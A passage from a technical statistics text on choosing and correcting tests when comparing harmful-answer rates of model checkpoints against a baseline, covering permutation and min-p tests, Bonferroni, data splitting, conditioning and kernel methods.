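The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but safety scores often tie because a harmful-or-harmless rating has only two values and the severity scale has five. Neuhäuser and Hothorn (2005), in *Maximum Tests are Adaptive Permutation Tests*, point out that ranks and pooled values are no longer independent when there are ties. The number of harmful answers in the pool, for example, affects how widely the gap between two checkpoints varies by chance.

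A permutation test solves this by calculating the threshold from the observed pool of outputs. The evaluator chooses a statistic after looking at the pool without checkpoint labels, then reshuffles the labels many times and records how often the statistic is at least as high as it is under the real labels. Reshuffling does not change the pool, so it cannot change the choice of statistic. The false-alarm probability is at most 5% for every possible pool, and so at most 5% overall. This guarantee covers any method of choosing the statistic that ignores which checkpoint produced which output, including one that uses the full text of the answers.

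For a single harmful-response rate, the evaluator can calculate the result of every reshuffle exactly. If the baseline gave 20 harmful fraud answers, the checkpoint needs 33 for an alarm. The normal approximation requires only 32, but the exact p-value for 32 is about 0.058. Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, it is better to swap the two answers to each prompt. Only the prompts on which the two ratings differ then affect the result, and under the null hypothesis either checkpoint is equally likely to have given the harmful answer. If the ratings differ on 30 prompts, there is an alarm when the checkpoint gave the harmful answer on at least 20 of them.

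As with any permutation test, the guarantee does not extend to a null hypothesis with a margin.

### What an evaluator may look at

Suppose the evaluator shuffles the baseline's answers together with the checkpoint's and finds that only three of the 4,000 have the worst severity rating. The share of worst-rated answers then has almost no chance of revealing a difference, and the evaluator can drop it from Menu B without a further correction. Similarly, revising a rubric does not add to the number of tests if the reviser works from shuffled, unlabelled answers and applies the new rubric to both checkpoints. This holds only if the reviser cannot tell which checkpoint wrote each answer. Removing the labels may not be enough, because two equally safe checkpoints can differ in style, and a reader who recognises the style can work out the labels.

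The evaluator can also use a blind rule to choose among the categories of Menu A. She adds the checkpoint's harmful answers to the baseline's in each category, then tests the category with the largest total. Under the null, the total carries no information about how the harmful answers divide between the two checkpoints, so the test keeps its 5% level. A real increase in harm raises a category's total, so the rule tends to pick the category where harm increased if all five had similar baseline rates. If hate speech had a baseline rate of 15% and the others 5%, the rule would almost always pick hate speech and rarely test fraud.

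The evaluator has to adopt this rule before seeing the baseline's results. In the running example, the baseline gave 20 harmful answers in each of the five categories, so the largest total and the largest gap always fall in the same category. Someone who adopts the rule after seeing those equal counts is therefore picking the worst-looking category. The 5% doesn't cover that choice, because it is an average over repetitions in which the baseline's counts vary too. If everyone on a team has already studied a stored baseline, the safest option is an automatic rule written down before the baseline ran.

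### Does adapting the test detect more?

O'Gorman compared the adaptive Hogg–Fisher–Randles test with the ordinary t test on 100,000 simulated data sets for each of nine distributions, with 15 observations per group. The difference between the groups was large enough for the t test to detect it about 80% of the time. The adaptive test did better on most distributions, but moderately worse on uniform, normal and two-peaked data.

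Büning ran a similar comparison, simulating 10,000 data sets per distribution, each with four groups of 20. The table shows how often each test detected a difference when the groups' centres were 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations from a common point. The F test is the standard test for comparing several means.

| Shape of the data | F test | Adaptive, shape measured on the pool | Adaptive, shape measured within each group |
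|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| Uniform (short tails) | 68.5% | 78.9% | 84.9% |
| Double exponential (long tails) | 69.2% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 69.9% | 94.1% | 96.2% |

Adapting the test loses a few percentage points of power on normal data and gains up to 24 on skewed data. The case for adapting is weaker with small samples, because the rule then often misclassifies the shape of the data. In Neuhäuser and Hothorn's simulation with ten observations per group, an adaptive test detected a difference between uniform samples 75.8% of the time, while the best of the tests it could select did so 88.0% of the time. They give 20 per group as the minimum. A safety suite has far more answers than that, but the choice of test can still be unstable. O'Gorman notes that near the boundary between two tests, one slightly different value can switch the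 rule from one to the other and change the p-value considerably.

The last two columns of the table are relevant to the objection in *On the two-sample adaptive distribution-free test* (Hüsler, 1987) that pooling two groups distorts the shape of the data when the groups really differ. Two well-separated groups look like one wide group with short tails, so the rule may pick the wrong test when there is a difference to detect. Hüsler proposed measures of shape that a shift does not affect. Büning's simulations confirm the distortion. With uniform data and no difference between groups, the pooled measures correctly identified short tails in 9,911 of 10,000 data sets. This fell to 6,128 when the groups' centres ranged from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations. Measures taken within each group and then averaged stayed above 9,700.

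But measuring the shape within each group requires the labels, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. In Büning's simulations, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4.8% to 6.0% for the within-group version and from 4.4% to 5.3% for the pooled version. The within-group version had slightly higher detection rates, but Büning hesitates to credit it for them because part of the gain may come from its higher false-alarm rate. The distortion is worst for large differences, which most tests detect anyway. The pooled version is the better choice for an evaluator who has promised a 5% level.

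Behnen (1983), in *Adaptive rank tests*, raises an objection that matters more for safety work. Adaptive tests of this kind are designed to detect a shift, in which every score in one group moves by the same amount. Behnen argues that tests which estimate the best points for a shift fail when the real difference takes another form, and proposes estimating the points from the ranks of the two groups instead. In 3,000 simulated data sets per case, with 20 or 40 observations per group, this alternative performed about as well as the Wilcoxon test where that test is nearly optimal, and much better when the groups differed only in the middle of the distribution.

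Safety rarely declines uniformly across answers. More often, a model that used to refuse almost everything starts giving a few terrible answers. Toxicity scores are usually right-skewed, with most answers near zero, so the Hogg–Fisher–Randles rule would tend to choose the test that gives no points to the upper half of the scores. If 2% of a checkpoint's answers went from mild to extremely toxic, this test would hardly register the change. Its false-alarm rate would still be 5%, so the problem is only missed alarms. To reduce them, the evaluator can fill the menu with statistics suited to the harms that matter, such as the share of answers above a toxicity limit, and use the pool only to choose among them.

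### Splitting the data

Evaluators who want to use the labels when choosing a test can set aside some of the data to choose with. They might look at 120 of the 400 prompts in each category, pick the category with the largest rise in harm, and test it at the 5% level on its other 280 prompts. The answers used for testing are independent of those used for choosing, so the test keeps its 5% level however the evaluator chose it. This works for any null hypothesis, including one with a margin, and doesn't require counting the alternatives. If the prompts are a sample from a wider pool, the split has to be by prompt. If evaluators instead chose using one answer to each prompt and tested using another answer to the same prompt, any chance peculiarities of the sampled prompts would affect both the choice and the test.

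Using some of the data to choose the statistic leaves less for the test. In *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) measured how the share used for choosing affects how often the test misses real differences. They studied kernel tests, which compare two sets of data using a function for the similarity of two items (the kernel). The choice of kernel largely determines which differences the test can detect. The experiments used three kinds of data, including small images of handwritten digits, and 5,000 trials per setting. On a simple problem with one candidate kernel, using more data for choosing meant more missed differences, as expected with nothing to choose. With two candidates, the share made less difference. With six, the test did badly both when the share was 10%, which was too little to learn a good combination of kernels, and when it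 was 80%, which left too little data for the test. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the best share depends on the problem and that, in general, it can't be determined in advance.

When the task was to pick a single kernel from a short list instead of a weighted combination, using 10% of the data for the choice consistently beat the other splits. In the running example, 10% is not the best split. If the fraud rate doubles from 5% to 10% and the other rates stay the same, 40 prompts per category identify fraud as the worst category only about half the time. The whole procedure then flags fraud about 41% of the time, compared with 51% when 120 prompts per category are used for choosing and about 49% when 200 are used. Picking the wrong category makes it impossible to detect the increase, because the other four categories have none, whereas several kernels may be able to detect the same difference.

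### Conditioning on the choice

Evaluators can also use all the data twice if they adjust the threshold for what the choice revealed. Instead of asking how often a fraud statistic this high would occur by chance, they ask how often it would occur among runs in which fraud looked worst. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for statistics that are jointly normal. For independent categories it reduces to

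adjusted p-value = smallest p-value / second-smallest p-value.

To see why, suppose the second-smallest p-value is 0.20. Fraud looked worst, so its p-value must lie between 0 and 0.20, and under the null every value in that range is equally likely. A fraud p-value of 0.004 is in the lowest 2% of the range, so the evaluator raises an alarm.

Conditioning works poorly when several categories look bad at once. In the Holm example, where the two smallest p-values were 0.004 and 0.011, Bonferroni flagged one category and Holm two. Conditioning flags none, because its adjusted p-value is 0.004/0.011, or 0.36. It tests whether the worst category stands out from the second worst, which is the wrong comparison for a checkpoint that has deteriorated in every category. Kübler and colleagues noticed a related weakness on the digit images with two candidate kernels, where the 10% split did slightly better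 than conditioning. They suggest that the conditional test becomes very conservative when the runner-up is high, but acknowledge that their analysis is incomplete. Their preferred method avoids the problem by learning a weighted combination of the candidates, and it did at least as well as every split they tried.

The next table compares these methods with Bonferroni for one checkpoint and five categories of 400 prompts each. The first results column gives the chance of an alarm on fraud when only the rate for fraud has doubled, from 5% to 10%. The second gives the chance of at least one alarm when the rates for all five categories have doubled from 5% to 10%. All figures are normal approximations.

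| Method | Only fraud doubled | All five doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud test planned in advance | 85% | 85% |
| Category with the most harmful answers in the pool | 80% | 91% |
| Bonferroni across five categories | 64% | 99% |
| Conditioning on the worst-looking category | 58% | 33% |
| Splitting, with 120 prompts for choosing | 51% | 73% |

Bonferroni does better than both splitting and conditioning here, which is a strong argument for it when there are few candidate statistics and the evaluator can list them all. Choosing from the pool does better than Bonferroni when only fraud has changed, but it depends on the five categories starting from similar rates. Bonferroni's advantage over splitting shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because its threshold keeps falling while a split uses the same share of the data however many there are.

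Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, defend conditioning for a different reason, which is that its error guarantee holds separately for each possible choice. A regulator can therefore treat the chosen hypothesis as given when judging the evidence. They consider a family-wise guarantee unnecessarily strict when the experimenter wants to test only one hypothesis. This reasoning suits a medical trial that ends with one question about one group of patients, but it suits safety screening less well because the evaluator wants to know about a rise in any category.

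Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods in *DUAL*. They learn a varied set of kernels on one part of the data, then select among them and test on the rest, adjusting for the selection. They also found that a random subset of five kernels could outperform the full set of 20, so a larger set of candidates can reduce the chance of detection even when the false-alarm rate is controlled.

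### How a stored baseline carries a choice forward

Suppose fraud looked worst at checkpoint 1, so the evaluator decides to test only fraud at checkpoint 2, at the 5% level. Checkpoint 2's answers did not influence this decision, but the test compares them with the same stored baseline answers as before, which did, so the split is not clean. Fraud may have looked worst because checkpoint 1 was unlucky or because the baseline was lucky. If the baseline was lucky, checkpoint 2 will look bad too.

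In the earlier notation, the fraud statistics for the two checkpoints are

z₁ = (B + C₁)/√2 and z₂ = (B + C₂)/√2,

with a correlation of 0.5. If no category has become worse, the largest of five independent values of z₁ averages 1.16. The value of z₂ in the same category then averages half of that, 0.58, when it should average zero. Its standard deviation is 0.93, so it exceeds 1.645 about 12.6% of the time. In terms of answers, the baseline's count in the chosen category is on average between three and four harmful answers lower than its true rate implies.

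Freidling and colleagues describe a close parallel in medicine. A trial first recruits patients with high and low genetic risk, finds that a therapy looks promising in the high-risk group, and recruits only high-risk patients in the second stage. If the final analysis combines both stages as though the high-risk group had been chosen from the start, it counts the first-stage luck that led to the choice as evidence for the therapy. Excluding the first stage from the final test or conditioning on the choice solves the problem.

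The evaluator can fix this by running the baseline on the 400 fraud prompts again and comparing checkpoint 2 with only the new answers. If the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about only those prompts, z₂ is then independent of z₁ and the false-alarm rate returns to 5%. Sampling four baseline answers per prompt at the outset would only lower the correlation to 0.2 and the false-alarm rate to about 7.7%. An evaluator who cannot run the baseline again can use the Bonferroni threshold for five categories, 0.01, which is valid however the category was chosen. The actual false-alarm rate is then about 3%.

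If the prompts are a sample from a wider pool of requests, the choice of prompts affects both comparisons, so new answers to the same prompts are not enough to make the comparisons independent. In the extreme case, every model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so rerunning the baseline produces identical answers. If checkpoints 1 and 2 also fail on the same prompts, the second test repeats the first. The false-alarm rate is then 23%, and only new prompts would bring it back to 5%.

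A blind choice can also bias a later test, in the opposite direction. Suppose the evaluator picks the category with the most harmful answers in the pool of baseline and checkpoint 1, then tests that category at checkpoint 2 against the stored baseline. The baseline probably gave unusually many harmful answers in that category, which makes checkpoint 2 look safer than it is. The false-alarm rate drops to about 0.8%, and the evaluator misses more real increases. To keep the 5% level, the evaluator has to make a new blind choice at each checkpoint, using only the pool of that checkpoint and the baseline.

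### One valid choice at each of twenty checkpoints

A valid choice of statistic controls the false-alarm rate of only one comparison. If the evaluator makes such a choice at each of 20 checkpoints and tests each at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is one, the same as with a single fixed statistic. The evaluator therefore still needs to correct for the 20 checkpoints, but not for the five categories. Dropping the correction for categories raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0005 to 0.0025 and lowers the number of harmful fraud answers needed for an alarm from 46 to 42.

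Dunnett's more lenient threshold of 0.0041 is not safe here, because it relies on a correlation between tests that disappears when the chosen statistic measures fraud at one checkpoint and hacking at the next. With 20 independent tests, a threshold of 0.0041 would give a family-wise error rate of about 8%.

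## Repeating the choice inside a permutation test

An evaluator can choose the statistic after seeing the checkpoint labels, and still use all the data, if the choice follows a rule that a computer can repeat. The evaluator writes down the rule, reshuffles the labels many times and applies the whole rule to each reshuffled dataset. For example, the rule "test the category that looks worst" might pick fraud in the real data, hacking in the first reshuffle and self-harm in the second.

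Choosing the category once and reshuffling afterwards doesn't correct for the choice. Suppose fraud looks worst in the real data and the evaluator reshuffles only the fraud answers. The real statistic is the highest of five, but each reshuffled statistic comes from a category fixed beforehand. The false-alarm rate is 23%, the same as without reshuffling. It returns to 5% if the program searches all five categories for the worst one in every reshuffle.

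### The min-p test

The min-p test uses the rule "pick the statistic with the smallest p-value". For one checkpoint and the five scores of Menu B, it works as follows.

1. Score all 4,000 answers on all five measures, keeping each answer's five scores together.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether the baseline's answer and the checkpoint's answer swap labels. Do this 1,999 times to get 1,999 reshuffled datasets, and add the real one to make 2,000.
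3. Calculate the five statistics in each of the 2,000 datasets.
4. Convert each statistic to a p-value, which is the share of the 2,000 datasets where that statistic is at least as high.
5. Record the smallest of the five p-values in each dataset.
6. Find the share of the 2,000 datasets whose smallest p-value is as low as the real one's or lower. This share is the final p-value, and the evaluator raises an alarm if it is 5% or less.

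The proof assumes only exchangeability, which here means that swapping the labels on the two answers to a prompt does not change the probability of the data. If the checkpoint does not differ from the baseline, the real labelling is equivalent to another random labelling. Steps 3 to 5 treat all 2,000 datasets alike, so the real dataset's smallest p-value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 2,000. An alarm requires a rank of 100 or better, so its probability is 100/2,000, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

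This argument would still hold if step 5 replaced the minimum with any other written rule for choosing or combining the five scores. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) note in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* that the false-alarm guarantee holds for any statistic when the labels are exchangeable under the null.

The max-T test uses the largest standardised statistic instead of the smallest p-value. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) describes a version in which a cut-off is acceptable if (1 + the number of reshuffles whose maximum reaches it)/(B + 1) is at most 5%, where B is the number of reshuffles. Max-T and min-p agree when all the statistics have the same null distribution. When the null distributions differ, a statistic with a long upper tail can dominate the maximum, and min-p weights the statistics more evenly.

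### What it gains over Bonferroni

The min-p threshold depends on how strongly the random errors in the five statistics are correlated. The table assumes normally distributed statistics with the same correlation between every pair. The third column gives the number of harmful answers out of 2,000 needed for the overall rate to trigger an alarm when the baseline gave 100. The last column gives the chance that the overall rate triggers an alarm if its true value has risen from 5% to 7%. Both columns ignore the gain from pairing.

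| Correlation of errors | p-value threshold | Harmful answers needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, whatever the correlation | 0.0100 | 135 | 63% |
| 0 | 0.0102 | 135 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.0127 | 134 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | 131 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 128 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 124 | 85% |

With independent errors, min-p is no better than Bonferroni in practice, so for continuous statistics like these, essentially all of its gain comes from correlated errors.

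*Combining Two Nonparametric Tests Of Location* (Blair, 2002) gives an example near the bottom of the table. Its rule takes the smaller p-value from two rank tests, the Wilcoxon test and one that replaces ranks with normal scores. The two tests usually agree closely, and the false-alarm rate at the 5% level was only 5.5% to 6.7% in simulations without correction. With thresholds from 500,000 random permutations, the rate was close to 5%, except for one pair of tiny, unequal groups. For 20 observations per group, Blair's cut-off corresponds to a p-value of about 0.043, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.025. The combined test had nearly as much power as the better of the two tests for the data.

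Min-p also has an advantage over Bonferroni when one of the statistics can't reach small p-values. In the earlier case, only three of 4,000 answers got the worst rating, so the p-value for the share of worst-rated answers can't be lower than about 1/8, even if all three came from the checkpoint. That is too high to trigger an alarm, so including this statistic doesn't reduce min-p's power, whereas Bonferroni still counts it as one of five tests.

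### Correlated scores do not imply correlated errors

Safety benchmarks often rank models similarly, which may tempt an evaluator to loosen the threshold. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Ability estimates from two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89 across the 134 models with complete data, so a model that refuses a lot on one tends to refuse a lot on the other.

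A threshold depends on a different correlation, the one between benchmark scores when a single unchanged model is evaluated repeatedly. The benchmarks use separate prompts, so there is generally no reason for an unlucky score on one to come with an unlucky score on the other. In the statistical model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, the probability of a safe answer depends on the evaluated model's ability and on properties of the prompt. The correlation between benchmarks comes from the abilities, and the remaining luck in each answer is independent. Their data can't measure that luck directly, because they collected one answer per prompt at temperature zero, which minimises randomness.

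The same applies to Menu A. Models with strong safety training probably have low harmful-response rates in all five categories, but chance variation in the hacking answers still doesn't affect the fraud answers. If an evaluator assumed a correlation of 0.89 between the errors, they would calculate a threshold of about 0.024, and the real false-alarm rate would be about 11%.

On Menu B, by contrast, the errors in compliance and toxicity can be correlated because both scores come from the same answers, even though the two were not closely linked across checkpoints in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues. A permutation test accounts for this correlation without having to estimate it, as long as it keeps each answer's scores together when it shuffles the labels.

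### Finding out which statistics changed

An alarm from the min-p test means that something differs between the checkpoint and the baseline. To identify the statistics responsible, the evaluator can use Westfall and Young's step-down procedure, which works like Holm's. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with the distribution of reshuffled minimums over all five statistics. If it is significant, the evaluator removes that statistic and compares the next smallest p-value with the reshuffled minimums over the remaining four, continuing until a p-value is not significant.

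If the p-values from the Holm example (0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.60) belonged to the five scores of Menu B, and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the successive thresholds would be about 0.019, 0.022, 0.026, 0.033 and 0.05. The procedure would flag four scores, compared with two for Holm and one for Bonferroni.

The standard proof that this controls the family-wise error rate assumes subset pivotality. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, define this to mean that the p-values of the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Reshuffling simulates the case where every null is true, so under this condition it gives the right joint distribution for the p-values of the nulls that are actually true. The minimum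 over all five p-values is at least as low as the minimum over those. Subset pivotality is sufficient for controlling the error rate but not necessary.

Menu A satisfies the condition, because reshuffling the fraud answers gives the right null distribution for fraud whatever has happened to the weapons answers. Menu B may not, for example if a checkpoint refuses more often but is much more toxic when it complies, so that its mean toxicity stays the same. The claim "mean toxicity has not risen" is then true, but the two sets of toxicity scores are no longer interchangeable. With thousands of answers and equal numbers from each model, the error rate for a difference in means should still be close to 5%, but the exact guarantee covers only the broader claim that nothing has changed.

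Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of tests grows, no single threshold can do appreciably better than the Westfall–Young threshold while controlling the family-wise error rate. They assume that the tests fall into independent blocks and that few of the nulls are false. In their extreme case, the tests within each block are perfectly correlated, and the threshold depends on the number of blocks. For 20 checkpoints with separate baselines and five identical scores each, the threshold would be 0.00256, compared with 0.0005 under Bonferroni.

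### Rules that search thousands of statistics

This approach extends to kernel tests. Their usual statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. The bandwidth determines how close two answers must be to count as similar. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) explains that the most popular bandwidth, the median distance between observations, works badly when the two sets differ at another scale.

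MMDAgg, the method of *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), tests every kernel in a collection and raises an alarm if any of them rejects at a corrected level. The evaluator gives each kernel a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and tests it at level u times its weight. Bonferroni would set u to 5%. MMDAgg instead searches for the largest u at which at most 5% of resampled datasets would trigger an alarm from any kernel. In a recent comparison of methods, *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 rounds of halving the search interval. One set gives the threshold for each kernel, and the other gives the probability that at least one kernel's statistic exceeds its threshold.

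The guarantee holds at any sample size, and MMDAgg kept its power with as many as 12,000 kernels. Bonferroni would have required a p-value of about 0.000004 for each kernel, and at least 240,000 permutations to reach it. MMDAgg can probably use a less strict threshold because kernels with neighbouring bandwidths give almost the same statistic. But it has a serious drawback for safety screening because it detects any difference in the answers. A checkpoint that only phrases its refusals differently would trigger an alarm, so the evaluator needs to apply MMDAgg to scores that measure harm.

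An evaluator may also be unsure whether harm has risen sharply in one category or slightly in all of them. If only fraud has doubled, from 5% to 10%, testing the worst category of Menu A with a Bonferroni correction raises an alarm about two-thirds of the time, while testing the overall rate does so only 40% of the time. If all five rates have risen from 5% to 7%, the worst-category test raises an alarm half the time and the overall test 85% of the time. Running both tests at the 2.5% level raises an alarm at least 55% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second. A min-p test over the two would do slightly better.

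Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Testing High Dimensional Parameters*, develop this idea for comparisons with many measurements. They build a family of statistics, from ones that add up many small differences to ones that depend only on the largest, and use the data to choose among them. In principle this takes one round of resampling to get each p-value and another inside it to calibrate the smallest p-value, but they reuse the first round instead of running the second. Because they use a bootstrap, their guarantee holds only in large samples.

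### Statistics with fitted weights

The rule can also fit a new statistic to each dataset. Suppose the evaluator combines the five categories of Menu A into one number, weighting each category by its rise in harm and ignoring those where harm fell. These weights make the real data look as bad as possible. If the program keeps the weights fixed while it reshuffles, the threshold for the combined z-score is 1.645 and the false-alarm rate is about 35%. If it recalculates them in every reshuffle, the threshold rises to about 2.73 and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

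Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, test whether an exposure is related to an outcome after accounting for other variables, called covariates. For instance, they might test whether editing one gene affects the activity of another. Their statistic uses weights from a fitted model that predicts the exposure from the covariates, and their algorithm refits this model after every permutation. The test is valid in samples of any size if permuting leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. A poor fit may reduce the test's power but doesn't raise its false-alarm rate.

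The condition fails when the exposure depends on the covariates, because shuffling breaks the link between them. In a safety evaluation, the exposure is which model gave the answer, and the covariates are properties of the prompt. These are unrelated if both models answer every prompt, but related if the evaluator ran a new checkpoint mainly on difficult prompts. With an ordinary shuffle, the prompts' difficulty would then count as evidence against the checkpoint. Ai and Niu show that dividing each statistic by its own estimated standard error, separately in the real data and in every permutation, can fix this in large samples under further conditions.

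### Reshuffling the right units

Shuffling answers across prompts, instead of swapping the two answers to each prompt, ignores the pairing and so overstates how much the gap varies by chance. Wang's rule of thumb is that pairing halves the variance. If so, a test at the 5% level that shuffles across prompts would have an actual false-alarm rate of about 1% and would miss increases that a paired test would catch.

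Clustered prompts cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 400 fraud prompts consist of 40 scenarios, sampled from a wider pool, with ten wordings each. If the gaps between the two models have a correlation of 0.3 across wordings of the same scenario, swapping prompts one at a time understates the variance by a factor of 3.7 and raises the false-alarm rate to about 20%. To restore the 5% level, the program has to swap all ten wordings of a scenario together. With only five scenarios, there would be 32 possible patterns of swaps, so no p-value could be lower than 0.031.

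The same reasoning applies to repeated answers. If each of two models answers every prompt four times, shuffling the eight answers to each prompt individually tests whether the models behave alike on these prompts. To generalize to the wider pool of prompts, the program has to keep each model's four answers to a prompt together.

Human decisions can also invalidate the test if the program doesn't repeat them in each reshuffle. Suppose the evaluator looks at the results, decides that the toxicity classifier is unreliable and runs min-p on the other four scores. The program repeats the choice among those four but not the decision to drop toxicity, which the evaluator might have kept if its result had looked alarming. Reshuffling can account for that decision only if someone can write it as a rule. Keeping toxicity in the test lowers the threshold only slightly when the errors are correlated.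 At a correlation of 0.8, the threshold is 0.019 for five scores and 0.022 for four.

### Reshuffling 20 checkpoints together

To test all 20 checkpoints at once, the evaluator can shuffle the 21 answers to each prompt among the 21 models and record the largest standardised gap between any checkpoint and the baseline in any category. The shuffled data reproduce the correlation from the shared baseline, so the threshold is close to the one from Dunnett's test. *Comparing a Large Number of Multivariate Distributions* (2019) proves that this general kind of permutation test can reliably detect differences confined to a few of many distributions.

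The null hypothesis here is that all 21 models are interchangeable. Rejecting it shows that some model differs from the others, but not which one. Elder, Carone and colleagues (2022) describe the trade-off in *A general adaptive framework for multivariate point null testing*: for any procedure that identifies which hypotheses fail and controls the family-wise error rate, some test of the joint null has at least as much power.

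Naming the checkpoint with the largest gap can go wrong because the reshuffled answers come from all 21 models. Suppose the baseline and checkpoint 1 both give harmful answers to 5% of fraud prompts, and safety training has lowered the rate to 1% for the other 19 checkpoints. The pooled rate is then about 1.4%. If the evaluator uses raw gaps, the reshuffled gaps vary only about half as much as the real gap between checkpoint 1 and the baseline. Checkpoint 1 then has about an 8% chance of a false alarm, even though the threshold is supposed to limit the chance of any false alarm across all 20 comparisons to 5%. Subset pivotality fails because the reshuffled result for checkpoint 1 depends on the other 19 checkpoints. It is safer to run 20 separate min-p tests, each swapping labels between one checkpoint and the baseline, and to apply Bonferroni or Holm to the 20 results.

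Joint reshuffling with the min-p rule also needs many reshuffles. Suppose an evaluator tests five categories at 20 checkpoints with 999 reshuffles, which makes 1,000 datasets including the real one. Each of the 100 statistics is at its highest in at least one dataset, which gives that dataset the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. About 70 datasets would share this minimum. The real data can at best tie with them, so the final p-value can't fall below about 0.07, and no checkpoint could trigger an alarm, however dangerous it was. With 9,999 reshuffles, the lowest possible final p-value falls to about 0.007. The max-T test avoids most of these ties because it compares the statistics themselves.

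### Learning one statistic from many comparisons

With many checkpoints, the evaluator can also use the comparisons to choose a statistic. If the checkpoints that become less safe tend to do so in hacking and fraud together, a statistic that gives more weight to those two categories will detect more of them. But learning the weights from the same data used for the test could raise the share of false alarms. *BONuS* (short for "bag of null statistics"; Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by hiding the real results among synthetic ones.

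For each checkpoint, the evaluator has a list of five standardised gaps. A computer generates further lists from the distribution that the gaps would have if nothing had changed, and mixes them with the real ones. The evaluator studies the mixture without knowing which lists are real, fits a statistic and marks out a region of suspicious values. The computer then reveals which lists outside the region are real, and the evaluator can use this information to refit the statistic and shrink the region. With m real and s synthetic lists, the estimated share of false alarms is

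(m/(s + 1)) × (synthetic lists in the region + 1)/(real lists in the region).

The evaluator stops when this estimate reaches the target, say 5%, and flags every checkpoint still in the region. Real lists from unchanged checkpoints and synthetic lists are exchangeable as long as their identities stay hidden, so the number of synthetic lists in the region indicates how many false alarms to expect. The procedure controls the false discovery rate even if the fitted statistic is poor.

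The gain in power can be large. In simulations with 180 to 500 measurements per comparison, the power of a standard chi-squared test fell from 44% to 2% as the number of measurements grew, while that of BONuS with repeated refitting fell only from 99.9% to 96.6%. Li and colleagues also applied BONuS to 1.67 million human comparisons of answers from 128 language models, to find models whose relative performance depended on the language. BONuS flagged more models than the chi-squared test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at every target they tried.

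The running example's 20 checkpoints are too few. Li and colleagues recommend between half and three times as many synthetic lists as real ones. With 60 synthetic lists and a 5% target, the estimate can't reach the target unless at least seven checkpoints are in the region. Flagging a single bad checkpoint would take 399 synthetic lists, which would make any pattern in the 20 real ones hard to see.

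The shared baseline is a more fundamental problem. The proof requires the lists from unchanged checkpoints to be independent draws from a known distribution. If the baseline happened to give unusually few harmful fraud answers, all 20 real lists would shift towards more fraud, but the synthetic lists would not. The fitted statistic would then pick out this shift, and the evaluator could flag most of the checkpoints by mistake. Generating a separate set of baseline answers for each checkpoint would solve the problem for conclusions about these 2,000 prompts, but it would require 38,000 more answers.

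## Correcting for choices made after reading the outputs

A permutation test can repeat a choice only if someone can write it down as a rule. The evaluator who read the answers and noticed that checkpoint 12 was oddly helpful with forged invoices was not following a rule. If the answers had been slightly different, the same person might have noticed tax fraud, a strange tone or nothing at all, and no program can reproduce that choice.

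A correction is still possible if there is a limit on how strongly the choice of test depends on the data. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines when a p-value correction is valid. The correction is a function γ that turns the promised level α into a threshold γ(α). The evaluator looks at the data, chooses a test and raises an alarm if its p-value is at most γ(α). The correction is valid for that way of choosing if the false-alarm probability is at most α for every α between 0 and 1.

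### Counting the bits in a choice

Imagine a twin evaluator who works in the same way but reads a separate dataset generated by the same process. The twin's choice of test does not depend on random variation in the original data. So if the original evaluator runs the twin's test on the original data with threshold c, the false-alarm probability is at most c.

Max-information measures how far a real choice can depart from this ideal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A choice carries at most k bits of max-information about the data, with slack β, if every event involving the data and the choice satisfies

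P(event) ≤ 2^k × P(event if the twin had made the choice) + β.

Rogers and colleagues prove that testing at the threshold c = (α − β)/2^k is then valid. Let the event be a false alarm, meaning that the chosen test's null hypothesis is true and its p-value is at most c. This has probability at most c with the twin's choice, and therefore at most 2^k × c + β = α with the real choice. For example, if α is 0.05 and the choice carries 3 bits with a slack of 0.01, the threshold is 0.04/8 = 0.005.

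Finding k is difficult. Suppose that the data fully determine which of ten tests the evaluator picks, and that each is equally likely when nothing has changed. Learning the choice then makes the datasets that lead to it ten times as probable, so k is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the threshold with no slack is 0.005. But if the evaluator picks one of the tests only once in a thousand runs, that choice alone raises k to 10 bits and lowers the threshold with no slack to 0.00005. When there are ten tests and the selection probabilities are unknown, the general bound on k is log₂(10/β) bits. The least strict threshold this bound allows is 0.00006, about 80 times stricter than Bonferroni's.

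### Why Bonferroni is the price of a free choice

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, avoid this problem with a different measure. For each test on the menu, take the highest probability with which any dataset would lead the evaluator to pick it, and add these up:

exp(leakage) = Σ over tests of (max over datasets of P(test picked | dataset)).

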